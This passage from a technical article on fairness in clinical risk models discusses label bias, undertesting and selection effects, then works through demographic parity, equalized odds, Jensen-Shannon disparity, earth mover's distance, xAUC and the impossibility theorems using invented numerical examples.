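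Some guidance implies that a parity check would have exposed the fault. In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) call demographic parity important when a dataset has known historical biases. The decision tree from Matos and colleagues also steers users away from relying on the recorded outcome in such cases.

Enforcing demographic parity would have been the wrong correction, because it would have reduced the number of Black patients in the programme. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above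 the cut-off to 46.5%.

Comparing selection rates among patients with the same number of chronic conditions would have revealed the problem, but a team that has this count can use it as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome that the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
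|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share and captured more illness but less future spending. The manufacturer confirmed the original fault in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the remedy was a better label rather than parity.

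The new label, a count of chronic conditions, may still understate Black patients' illness, because it depends partly on diagnoses and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9).

A team that has no better label can still reduce the harm from using a proxy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares two models that predict costs, using data from the same case. The model that used only current health found more high-need patients than the one that also used past costs and demographics, however many places were available. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose modelling the error in the proxy. If predictions change a lot under different plausible assumptions about that error, the team does not know enough to rely on the proxy.

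### Equalized odds with undiagnosed patients

Unequal testing can also distort the data used to train a model. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often label untested patients as not having the disease. Developers of many sepsis and hospital infection models do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else. If doctors test one group less, they may miss more of its cases, and those patients are then labeled as not having the disease.

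Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" to mean that groups are tested at different overall rates, and "undertesting" to mean that one group is tested less than another at the same risk. A team should look for undertesting in particular, because overall testing rates can differ for good reason when risk differs, and can match even when doctors are failing to test high-risk patients in one group.

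An invented example shows how undertesting can affect equalized odds. Two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Doctors diagnose all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of diagnosed patients and 10% of healthy patients. It also flags 10% of the undiagnosed ill patients in group B, whom the records count as healthy, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly on the recorded outcome.

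| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged (recorded TPR) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Recorded non-cases flagged (recorded FPR) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Undiagnosed patients flagged | None to flag | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All ill patients flagged (true TPR) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 110 |

The model misses almost three times as many ill patients in group B, though the exact number depends on what we assume about undiagnosed patients. The model could flag anywhere from none to 90 of them without changing the recorded rates, so the true TPR in group B could be anywhere from 40% to 85%, and only new tests could narrow that range.

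The Jensen-Shannon disparity between the groups' flags is also 0 if the team calculates it separately for recorded cases and non-cases. Between whole groups it is about 0.005 bits, because the selection rates are 24% and 17%. The two groups are equally ill, so the parity gap is a correct warning here, unlike in the cost example. But the team would need outside evidence to know that the groups are equally ill, because the recorded base rates are 20% and 10%.

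A model can produce this pattern only if some predictor helps distinguish the groups. Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting creates no gap in how well a model ranks patients when the groups have identical predictors and risks. When the predictors differ, the result depends on which group doctors undertest. Undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap under simplifying assumptions, including that the predictors perfectly separate ill and healthy patients. Chang and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which low scores lead doctors to order even fewer tests for the undertested group.

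### Patients missing from the data

Even accurately recorded outcomes can mislead if the dataset omits patients who would change the comparison between groups. The American Heart Association's Get With The Guidelines heart failure score estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital, and hospitals use it to help decide whom to admit to intensive or specialist care. Its developers used records of patients hospitalized with heart failure. Black patients in those records died less often than expected, and the score includes race and assigns Black patients a lower risk. Critics fear that this directs intensive care away from them.

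Coots and colleagues suggest that selection may explain the lower mortality. Earlier research found that patients who had already seen one of a hospital's cardiologists were much more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and that access to those cardiologists differed by race. Black patients admitted to the service might therefore have had better care beforehand, and a lower risk of death, than Black patients with heart failure in general.

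This explanation is plausible but unproven. The cited research concerns admission to a cardiology service, whereas the score's data came from patients in hospital with heart failure. A direct test would be to follow everyone who arrived with heart failure, admitted or not, and compare deaths between the groups among patients equally ill on arrival.

If the explanation is right, the score could be accurate for patients like those in the original data but too low for Black patients elsewhere. Coots and colleagues give the example of safety-net hospitals, which treat many people with poor access to care. Good results on the original data would not rule this out. According to Pfohl and colleagues, an ideal model that uses both the predictors and group membership still works in the wider population if entry into the data depends only on those variables. If entry also depends on the outcome, the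 same score can correspond to different risks in different groups, and a team cannot detect this without knowing how patients entered the data.

Equalizing selection rates would not correct the score either. It would give Black patients more places in intensive care at the original hospitals, where their true risk may be lower, and leave the estimates wrong at the safety-net hospitals.

### AEquity: more data or a different outcome

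*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method for choosing between collecting more data and changing the outcome. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct them. Developers train the autoencoder on samples of increasing size from each group and measure how quickly the errors fall. The resulting value, AEq, is higher when a group's data are harder to learn and the model needs more samples.

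The developers first calculate AEq by group for each candidate outcome. A large difference suggests that the outcome picks out different kinds of patient in each group, so they choose the outcome with the smallest difference. They then calculate AEq for the groups combined. If combining the groups does not raise AEq, the developers use a balanced sample. If it does, the groups differ in more complex ways, and the developers collect more data from the disadvantaged group.

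On data from the cost algorithm case, AEquity found the known fault using only 1,024 patients. Among patients classed as high-risk by total costs, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the outcome was chronic conditions instead of total costs, the difference was indistinguishable from 0.

The other tests are less convincing. In chest X-rays, data collection guided by AEquity reduced the gap between Black and white patients in the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the finding higher than a random patient without it. But in the case of lung consolidation, where the gap shrank by 29%, the AUC fell for both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

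For a mortality model, AEquity ranked deaths within five years above deaths within one year as the outcome to predict, because the groups' AEq values were closer together for five-year deaths. But nothing suggests that the survey recorded one-year deaths less accurately, and a clinician who needs a one-year prognosis can't use a five-year one.

A small difference in AEq therefore does not show that an outcome measures the right thing. A large one could also reflect a true difference in how a disease presents. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* acknowledges that AEquity cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias, and that replacing a distorted label requires clinical expertise. A team can use AEquity to decide which labels to investigate first.

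### When a true difference comes from injustice

Matos and colleagues also classify metrics as "bias-preserving" or "bias-transforming". A bias-preserving metric compares predictions with the recorded outcomes, so a model that predicted them perfectly would pass. Equalized odds is bias-preserving, as is Jensen-Shannon disparity calculated within each outcome. Demographic parity and whole-group Jensen-Shannon disparity are bias-transforming, because a perfect predictor fails them whenever recorded base rates differ between groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the related criticism that a model can satisfy equalized odds or calibration and still preserve an existing bias.

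These names can make the bias-transforming metrics sound better than they are, because "bias" covers both errors in the records and true differences in disease. Matos and colleagues, for example, count disparities in both disease prevalence and access to care as inequities that a label may encode. A team should try to correct records that are wrong, but people disagree about what a model should do when the records are right and the difference they show results from injustice.

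Lung cancer illustrates the case for accepting the difference. Black men in the United States have higher rates of lung cancer than men in any other racial or ethnic group. Researchers attribute this to social conditions such as exposure to carcinogens and access to care. Coots and colleagues report that one risk model puts 74% of Black people and 62% of white people in a screening trial above the 2% threshold. The difference in cancer rates is real whatever its cause, and enforcing demographic parity would mean withholding scans from some Black people who would benefit.

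However, the same disadvantage can count against Black Americans when a model predicts a different outcome. Another model predicts the years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower life expectancy, also for social reasons, so they may have fewer years to gain. Coots and colleagues describe this as a risk of label bias. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible could reply that the label is accurate and that shorter lives do reduce the benefit. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether an unjustly short life expectancy should count against a patient.

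Carbunaru and colleagues modelled five-year survival after surgery to remove the bladder. They chose equalized odds partly because they had no major concern about historical or measurement bias. Deaths are hard to misrecord, but the researchers also cite racial and sex disparities in whether and when patients with bladder cancer receive treatment. In their data, 80% of Black men died within five years, compared with 68% of Asian men. If delayed treatment explains part of that gap, the outcome data reflect injustice even though they are accurate.

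A patient who wants an honest prognosis should still get the most accurate estimate. But if a hospital used the score to reserve scarce operations for the patients most likely to survive, Black men could miss out on surgery because their care had been delayed earlier, and a more accurate score would not fix that problem.

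## Calculating the three measures on one model

Once a team trusts its outcome data, it can calculate all three measures from one table of scores and outcomes. In an invented example, a model gives each patient in two groups of 1,000 a score of 5%, 20% or 50%. The recorded outcomes are correct, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Risk score | Group A: patients | With the outcome | Without it | Group B: patients | With the outcome | Without it |
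|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | 250 | 125 | 125 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 110 | 890 |

The base rate is 20% in group A and 11% in group B. The groups differ only in how many patients are at each level of risk.

### Gaps at one threshold

At a decision threshold of 20%, the model flags 500 patients in group A and 200 in group B.

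| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 200 of 1,000 (0.20) | 0.30 |
| TPR | 175 of 200 (0.875) | 70 of 110 (0.636) | 0.239 |
| FPR | 325 of 800 (0.406) | 130 of 890 (0.146) | 0.260 |
| PPV | 175 of 500 (0.35) | 70 of 200 (0.35) | 0 |

The model's selection rates differ by 30 percentage points between the two groups, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails both conditions of equalized odds, but flagged patients in either group have a 35% chance of the outcome. If the clinic raises the threshold to 50%, the gaps shrink to 15 percentage points for the selection rate, 17 for the true positive rate and 10 for the false positive rate.

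Software may combine the gaps in the two error rates into a single figure. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the two gaps, which would be 0.26 for this model. Taking the larger gap prevents the two from cancelling out, but the result doesn't show which error rate is responsible.

### The Jensen-Shannon formula

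The Jensen-Shannon calculation uses the share of each group at each score, without a threshold. Call group A's distribution P, group B's Q, and their average M:

P = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25)
Q = (0.80, 0.10, 0.10)
M = (0.65, 0.175, 0.175)

The formula compares the entropy of these distributions. Entropy measures how uncertain a patient's score is before anyone looks at it. For a distribution with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

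H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Jensen-Shannon disparity is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the two groups:

JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here H(P) is 1.500 bits, H(Q) is 0.922 and H(M) is 1.284, so:

JSD = 1.284 − 0.750 − 0.461 = 0.073 bits

Dalton, Benish and Krieger (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Measure for Balance Assessment in Comparative Clinical Studies*, write the same quantity as an average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

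JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

This version shows which scores contribute most to the total. In the example, the 5% score contributes 0.025 bits and the other two contribute 0.024 bits each.

The table adds the same calculation within each outcome, which measures departure from equalized odds.

| Patients compared | Group A: shares at 5%, 20%, 50% | Group B: shares at 5%, 20%, 50% | JSD (bits) |
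|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.073 |
| With the outcome | 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 | 0.364, 0.182, 0.455 | 0.058 |
| Without the outcome | 0.594, 0.250, 0.156 | 0.854, 0.090, 0.056 | 0.063 |

These numbers are easier to understand as information about group membership. Before you see the score of a patient chosen at random from the 2,000, the patient is equally likely to come from either group, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A score of 5% lowers the chance that the patient comes from group A to 500 in 1,300, or 38%, and a score of 20% or 50% raises it to 71%. On average, 0.927 bits of uncertainty remain after you see the score, so the score removes 0.073 bits, which is the mutual information between the group and the score.

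The two quantities are equal here because the groups are the same size. In general, the mutual information equals a version of the disparity that weights each group by its share of patients, w:

I(A; S) = H(Σ wₐPₐ) − Σ wₐH(Pₐ)

The weights matter when one group is small. If group B had only 100 patients with the same mix of scores, the weighted disparity would fall to 0.023 bits, although each patient in group B would be treated as before. The maximum would also fall, from 1 bit to 0.44. The weighted version measures how much scores reveal about group membership across the whole clinic. Equal weights are safer for a fairness check because they don't make a disparity look smaller when it affects a minority.

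Published figures also differ in their units. Amazon Web Services' *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)* gives a range of 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, so its Clarify software uses natural logarithms. On that scale, 0.073 bits becomes 0.051. Some researchers instead report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, and 0.073 bits then becomes 0.27. Both quantities are often abbreviated JSD, so a report should state which one it uses and the base of the logarithm.

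### What a disparity of zero guarantees

The formula shows why a Jensen-Shannon disparity of 0 guarantees demographic parity at every threshold. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. If the disparity is 0, both groups must therefore have the same distribution as M, and so the same selection rate at every threshold, which is how Fairlearn defines demographic parity for a continuous prediction. By the same argument, a disparity of 0 within each outcome guarantees equalized odds.

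But parity at one threshold does not guarantee a disparity of 0. In a hypothetical group C, 500 patients score 5%, 450 score 20% and 50 score 50%. Its selection rate at a threshold of 20% matches group A's.

The Jensen-Shannon disparity between groups A and C is 0.073 bits, the same to three decimal places as between A and B, but at the 20% threshold one pair has a gap of 30 percentage points and the other has none.

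Applying the formula to the flags instead of the scores shows how much of the disparity affects decisions. Flags combine the scores into two categories, which can never increase the disparity. At the 20% threshold, the flags retain all 0.073 bits of disparity between groups A and B, but none of the 0.073 bits between A and C. If the clinic uses only one threshold, the two groups' selection rates show the same disparity in a form that clinicians can read.

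### Comparison with the earth mover's distance

Jensen-Shannon disparity is symmetric, so it would still be 0.073 bits if groups A and B swapped scores. A team must look at the average scores or selection rates to learn which group the model scores higher.

Jensen-Shannon disparity also does not measure how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scores 10% and everyone in the other scores 11%, a patient's group can always be identified from the score, so the disparity is at its maximum of 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if the second group scores 90%. The earth mover's distance is 0.01 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

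To match group B's scores to group A's, 15% of group B would have to move from 5% to 20%, and another 15% from 5% to 50%. The earth mover's distance is therefore:

0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.09

This equals the difference between the base rates of 20% and 11%, as it always does when scores are calibrated in both groups and one group's distribution is shifted upwards throughout.

| Comparison | Jensen-Shannon disparity (bits) | Earth mover's distance |
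|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B, all patients | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Groups A and B, with the outcome | 0.058 | 0.087 |
| Groups A and B, without the outcome | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| Groups A and C, all patients | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Everyone at 10% and everyone at 11% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Everyone at 10% and everyone at 90% | 1 | 0.80 |

Where a model departs most from equalized odds can depend on the measure. Jensen-Shannon disparity is larger among patients without the outcome, but the earth mover's distance is larger among patients with it, because more of their difference lies in the wide interval between 20% and 50%.

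The earth mover's distance is usually the better choice for risk scores because it is measured in units of predicted risk. But it doesn't show which group has higher scores either, and it ignores the threshold. If the threshold were 11%, the model that scores one group 10% and the other 11% would flag nobody in the first group and everybody in the second, but the earth mover's distance would be only 0.01.

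A team also needs the rates at its threshold, because the distance between groups' scores doesn't show how those rates differ. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, predicted heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease from the records of 250,509 Stanford patients. They trained one version of the model to make the scores of racial groups more alike within each outcome. Among patients without such an event, this cut the average earth mover's distance between racial groups from 0.0091 to 0.0011. But at the 7.5% threshold for considering a statin, the variation in FPR between racial groups rose from 0.45 to 0.56. Their measure of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it may have risen because the FPRs fell overall and not because the gaps widened.

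The same study updates the figures that Matos and colleagues quote for men and women who had an event. With a refined set of patients, the distance fell from 0.0144 to 0.0026.

### Bins, small samples and uncertainty

Most models give continuous scores, so an analyst usually has to sort them into bins before calculating Jensen-Shannon disparity. The choice of bins can decide the result. If one group's scores are all 10% and another's are all 11%, the disparity is 0 with bins ten percentage points wide, starting at 0%, but 1 bit with bins one point wide. Dalton and colleagues warn that using few categories can hide subtle differences between distributions. A team should choose its bins before seeing the results, put a boundary at every threshold that clinicians use, and check whether finer bins change the answer. The earth mover's distance does not need bins.

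More bins make another problem worse. Even if two groups have identical risks, two samples of patients will never have exactly the same scores. Jensen-Shannon disparity cannot be negative, so these chance differences always push it upwards. With k bins and samples of n₁ and n₂ patients, its average value when there is no true difference is roughly:

(k − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / (8 ln 2)

For ten bins and two groups of 100, this is about 0.03 bits. For two groups of 1,000, it is about 0.003.

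Dalton and colleagues list insensitivity to sample size as an advantage of the measure over significance tests. The underlying quantity does not grow just because a study enrols more people, but estimates of it do depend on sample size, and Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that they are more variable in small samples. The problem is worst for equalized odds, because few patients have the outcome. In the example, the value of 0.058 bits among patients with the outcome is estimated from 200 people in group A and 110 in group B, and chance would contribute about 0.005 bits. With a tenth of the data, there would be 20 and 11 such patients, and chance would contribute about 0.05 bits.

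A permutation test shows whether a disparity is larger than chance would explain:

1. Calculate the disparity on the real data.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the patients, keeping each group the same size, and calculate the disparity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffled results that are at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

For equalized odds, the analyst shuffles group labels only among patients with the same outcome. The average disparity across the shuffles also estimates how much disparity to expect from chance.

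A bootstrap interval shows how precise an estimate is. The analyst resamples each group with replacement, keeping its size the same, recalculates the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some patients have several visits in the data, the analyst should resample patients rather than visits, because one patient's visits are not independent. The bootstrap works well for gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR. The permutation test is better for checking whether Jensen-Shannon disparity could be zero, because almost every bootstrap value will be above 0 and resampling adds its own upward bias.

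In the example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 26 to 34 percentage points for the gap in selection rates and 22 to 30 for the gap in FPR. The interval for the TPR gap is wider, from 14 to 34, because only 310 of the 2,000 patients have the outcome.

Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, a study of a remote test for Parkinson's disease, shows why they matter. One of its models had a selection-rate ratio of 1.07 between the sexes, which is close to parity, but the standard deviation across bootstrap samples was 0.59, and the researchers drew no conclusion about sex. The ratio between the types of device that patients used was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is clear evidence of a difference.

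### Which groups to compare

The results also depend on how a team defines its groups. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied 418,000 visits to an emergency department in Boston. They divided four broad racial groups into 26 narrower ones that patients could choose for themselves, such as Chinese within Asian or Cape Verdean within Black. They then tested five risk scores on three outcomes: admission to hospital, death in hospital or a rapid transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

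For 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and metric, the machine learning models' performance varied more among the narrow groups inside each broad group than among the broad groups, in some cases more than twice as much. Comparing only white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients would have missed most of these differences.

However, not all of these gaps are faults in the model. Across the 26 groups, false positive and false negative rates correlated with how common the outcome was. Brazilian patients, for example, went into hospital less often than white patients overall, and the model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for them. Group B in the invented example has the same pattern, even though the scores there are perfectly calibrated. Movva and colleagues also found differences in calibration, in patients' symptoms and in how symptoms related to outcomes, so base rates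 cannot explain all the gaps. Their data come from one hospital, so the pattern for any particular group may differ elsewhere.

Narrower groups have fewer patients. The Cuban group had the fewest, with 250 patients and 779 visits. About 3% of all visits led to a return within 72 hours, and at that rate this group would have only about 23 return visits. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, and 26 tests at the usual 5% level would give about one even if no group differed. Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

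A team should also check combinations of characteristics. Suppose a model flags 60% of women and 40% of men in one racial group, and 40% of women and 60% of men in another. If all four subgroups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for each sex and each racial group, so separate checks on sex and race show no difference. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as "fairness gerrymandering". Jensen-Shannon disparity can compare all four subgroups at once, and here it would be 0.029 bits. The maximum for N equally weighted groups is log₂ N, or 2 bits for four groups. A single figure is only an initial check, because it does not show which groups differ.

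### Ranking patients across groups

When a hospital works down a ranked list, it matters whether a sick patient in one group ranks above a healthy patient in another. An AUC calculated separately for each group does not measure this. In the example, the AUC is 0.79 in group A and 0.76 in group B (counting ties as half), which suggests that the model works about equally well in both.

The cross-group AUC, or xAUC, takes the patient with the outcome from one group and the patient without it from the other:

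xAUC(a, b) = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Aᵢ = a, Yⱼ = 0, Aⱼ = b)

| Patient with the outcome | Compared with a patient without it in group A | Compared with a patient without it in group B |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| From group B | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The model ranks a group A patient with the outcome above a group B patient without it 89% of the time, but ranks a group B patient with the outcome above a group A patient without it only 66% of the time. If places are scarce, group B patients who will have the outcome are therefore more likely to lose places to group A patients who will not. However, the model is calibrated, so the gap is not evidence that its risk estimates are wrong.

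These measures are closely related to equalized odds. If the groups' score distributions matched within each outcome, all four figures in the table would be the same. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) applies a version of the measure to survival models, which predict when an event will happen. Models with larger cross-group gaps between men and women also tended to have score distributions that differed more among patients with the same outcome. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* reports that a standard survival model had a cross-group ranking score of 0.699 for white patients and 0.678 for Black patients.

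With many groups, the table of pairs becomes large. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues propose one figure for each group, the group-level AUC, which uses every pair of patients with at least one member of that group. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation for ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a test set of 166,088 people. The ordinary AUC was almost the same for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, at 0.781 and 0.777, but the group-level AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients.

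This summary can mislead. Wang and colleagues also calculated a version that accounts for when events happened, and it reversed the order, with 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for non-Hispanic patients. The order also reversed between Asian patients and both Black and white patients. In the invented example, the group-level AUC is 0.80 for both groups, because both figures include the same cross-group pairs and averaging hides the gap between 0.89 and 0.66. A team with only a few groups should use the full table.

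### Why the four-fifths rule is a poor test

These calculations don't determine how large a gap has to be before it matters. Many developers borrow the four-fifths rule, which treats a model as fair if the lowest selection rate is at least 80% of the highest. The ratio in the example is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40, so the model fails the rule.

The rule comes from US federal employment regulation, where a ratio below 80% can serve as initial evidence of discrimination. According to Fairlearn, such a ratio does not prove discrimination even there, and the rule has no validity outside that setting. Matos and colleagues add that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to represent the law on disparate impact.

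The four-fifths rule, which requires a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80, also works badly as a clinical standard. A model that flags 1% of one group and 2% of another fails with a ratio of 0.50, although the difference is one patient in 100, while a model that flags 72% and 90% passes with a difference of 18 patients in 100. In small groups, a model can fail by chance. For example, the ratio is 0.67 if the model flags four of 100 patients in one group and six of 100 in another.

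The result can also depend on whether an analyst compares true positive rates (TPRs) or false negative rates, although both describe the same errors. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* treats a ratio of false negative rates outside the range 0.8 to 1.25 as a fairness violation. If a model has TPRs of 95% and 90% in two groups, the ratio of TPRs is 0.95, which is within that range. The false negative rates are 5% and 10%, and their ratio of 2 is a violation.

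The four-fifths rule can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. The cost-based algorithm for care management selected white patients at 0.62 times the rate of Black patients, so an auditor who relied on the rule would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. But Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

Jensen-Shannon disparity has no accepted cut-off either, and a difference that could easily matter to a doctor can look negligible as a share of the maximum. Dalton and colleagues compared blood sugar in three groups of outpatients at the Cleveland Clinic and found a disparity of 0.0144 bits, less than 1% of the maximum of 1.585. Yet 82% of the reference group had a reading below 109 mg/dL, compared with 72% of patients from disadvantaged areas and 71% of elderly patients.

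It is better to convert the gap into numbers of patients and consider the harm to them. At the 20% threshold, the model misses 25 of the 200 patients with the outcome in group A and 40 of the 110 in group B. If group B had the same TPR as group A, the model would flag about 26 more of its patients with the outcome. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many extra false positives it would cause and how much harm they would do.

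### Who uses Jensen-Shannon measures

No published clinical prediction model appears to have been trained or judged on the Jensen-Shannon disparity between groups' risk scores. Researchers mostly use the measure to compare other things. Dalton and colleagues propose it for checking whether the treatment groups in a study are alike before comparing their results. *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* (Whitney, Baughan and colleagues, 2023) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the patients in a US collection of medical images with the national population. Clarify applies the divergence to labels, not scores, and Amazon Web Services says the tool is now closed to new customers.

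Lee and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare predictions between groups. When training a model, they add a penalty for departures from demographic parity and use the divergence to decide how strong the penalty should be. But they tested this on data about criminal reoffending and motor insurance claims, not on clinical data. Developers tend to choose other measures for the penalty itself. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones as the gap in average predictions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and two kernel-based measures.

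The closest clinical example of training a model to reduce Jensen-Shannon disparity is probably the cardiovascular model from Stanford. Pfohl and colleagues trained it alongside a second neural network that predicted each patient's group from the score and the outcome, and they trained the model to make those predictions less accurate. If the second network predicts as well as possible, this procedure reduces the mutual information between group and score within each outcome, which is the size-weighted Jensen-Shannon disparity. However, they selected and judged their fairness-trained models using the earth mover's distance, so even this study provides no clinical evidence about how much Jensen-Shannon disparity a team should accept.

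## What each target requires when outcome rates differ

The invented model with groups A and B is perfectly calibrated and uses the same threshold for everyone, yet it fails both demographic parity and equalized odds. When base rates differ, as they do here (20% and 11%), no realistic model can meet certain fairness criteria at the same time, even with more data or a better algorithm, so a team has to choose which to give up.

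### Equal error rates and equal predictive values

The conflict between equalized odds and equal PPVs follows from simple counting. In a group of N patients with base rate p, the model produces TPR × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two versions of this ratio equal gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

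If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so at least one of the other three quantities must differ too.

In the example, the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), are 0.25 in group A and 0.124 in group B, and the PPV is 35% in both. If a developer raised group B's TPR to group A's 87.5% and kept the PPV at 35%, group B's FPR would have to be 20%, about half of group A's 41%.

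The exception is a model with no false positives, which has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of 0 in both groups but could still miss cases. If unflagged patients must also be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, the only useful model that qualifies is one that makes no errors.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal TPRs, those base rates alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black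 defendants.

### The same conflict for risk scores

Reporting scores instead of flags does not avoid the problem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people with the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people without it.

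The proof is short. Let y be the average score of patients with the outcome and x the average score of patients without it. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone without the outcome scores 0% and everyone with it scores 100%. In the example, patients with the outcome score an average of 37% in group A and 28% in group B, while patients without it average 16% and 9%.

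Equalized odds at every threshold requires the groups' whole score distributions to match within each outcome. This is a stronger requirement than equal averages, so the theorem covers it too. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score with a Jensen-Shannon disparity of 0 within each outcome must be miscalibrated in at least one group.

### Demographic parity and perfect prediction

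A perfect model would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, because it would flag 20% of group A and 11% of group B. In their 2019 paper on counterfactual fairness, Pfohl and colleagues gave this as a reason to reject demographic parity for clinical prediction. The argument supports equalized odds less than it may seem to, because no clinical model is perfect and the best imperfect model will usually fail equalized odds as well.

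Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict with each other. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by:

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

When base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies equalized odds flags the groups at equal rates only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Sick patients are then no more likely to be flagged than healthy ones, so the model is no more useful than flagging patients at random.

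Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum cost for demographic parity. They define a group's error as the share of its members whom the model classifies wrongly, and prove that under demographic parity:

error in group A + error in group B ≥ difference in base rates

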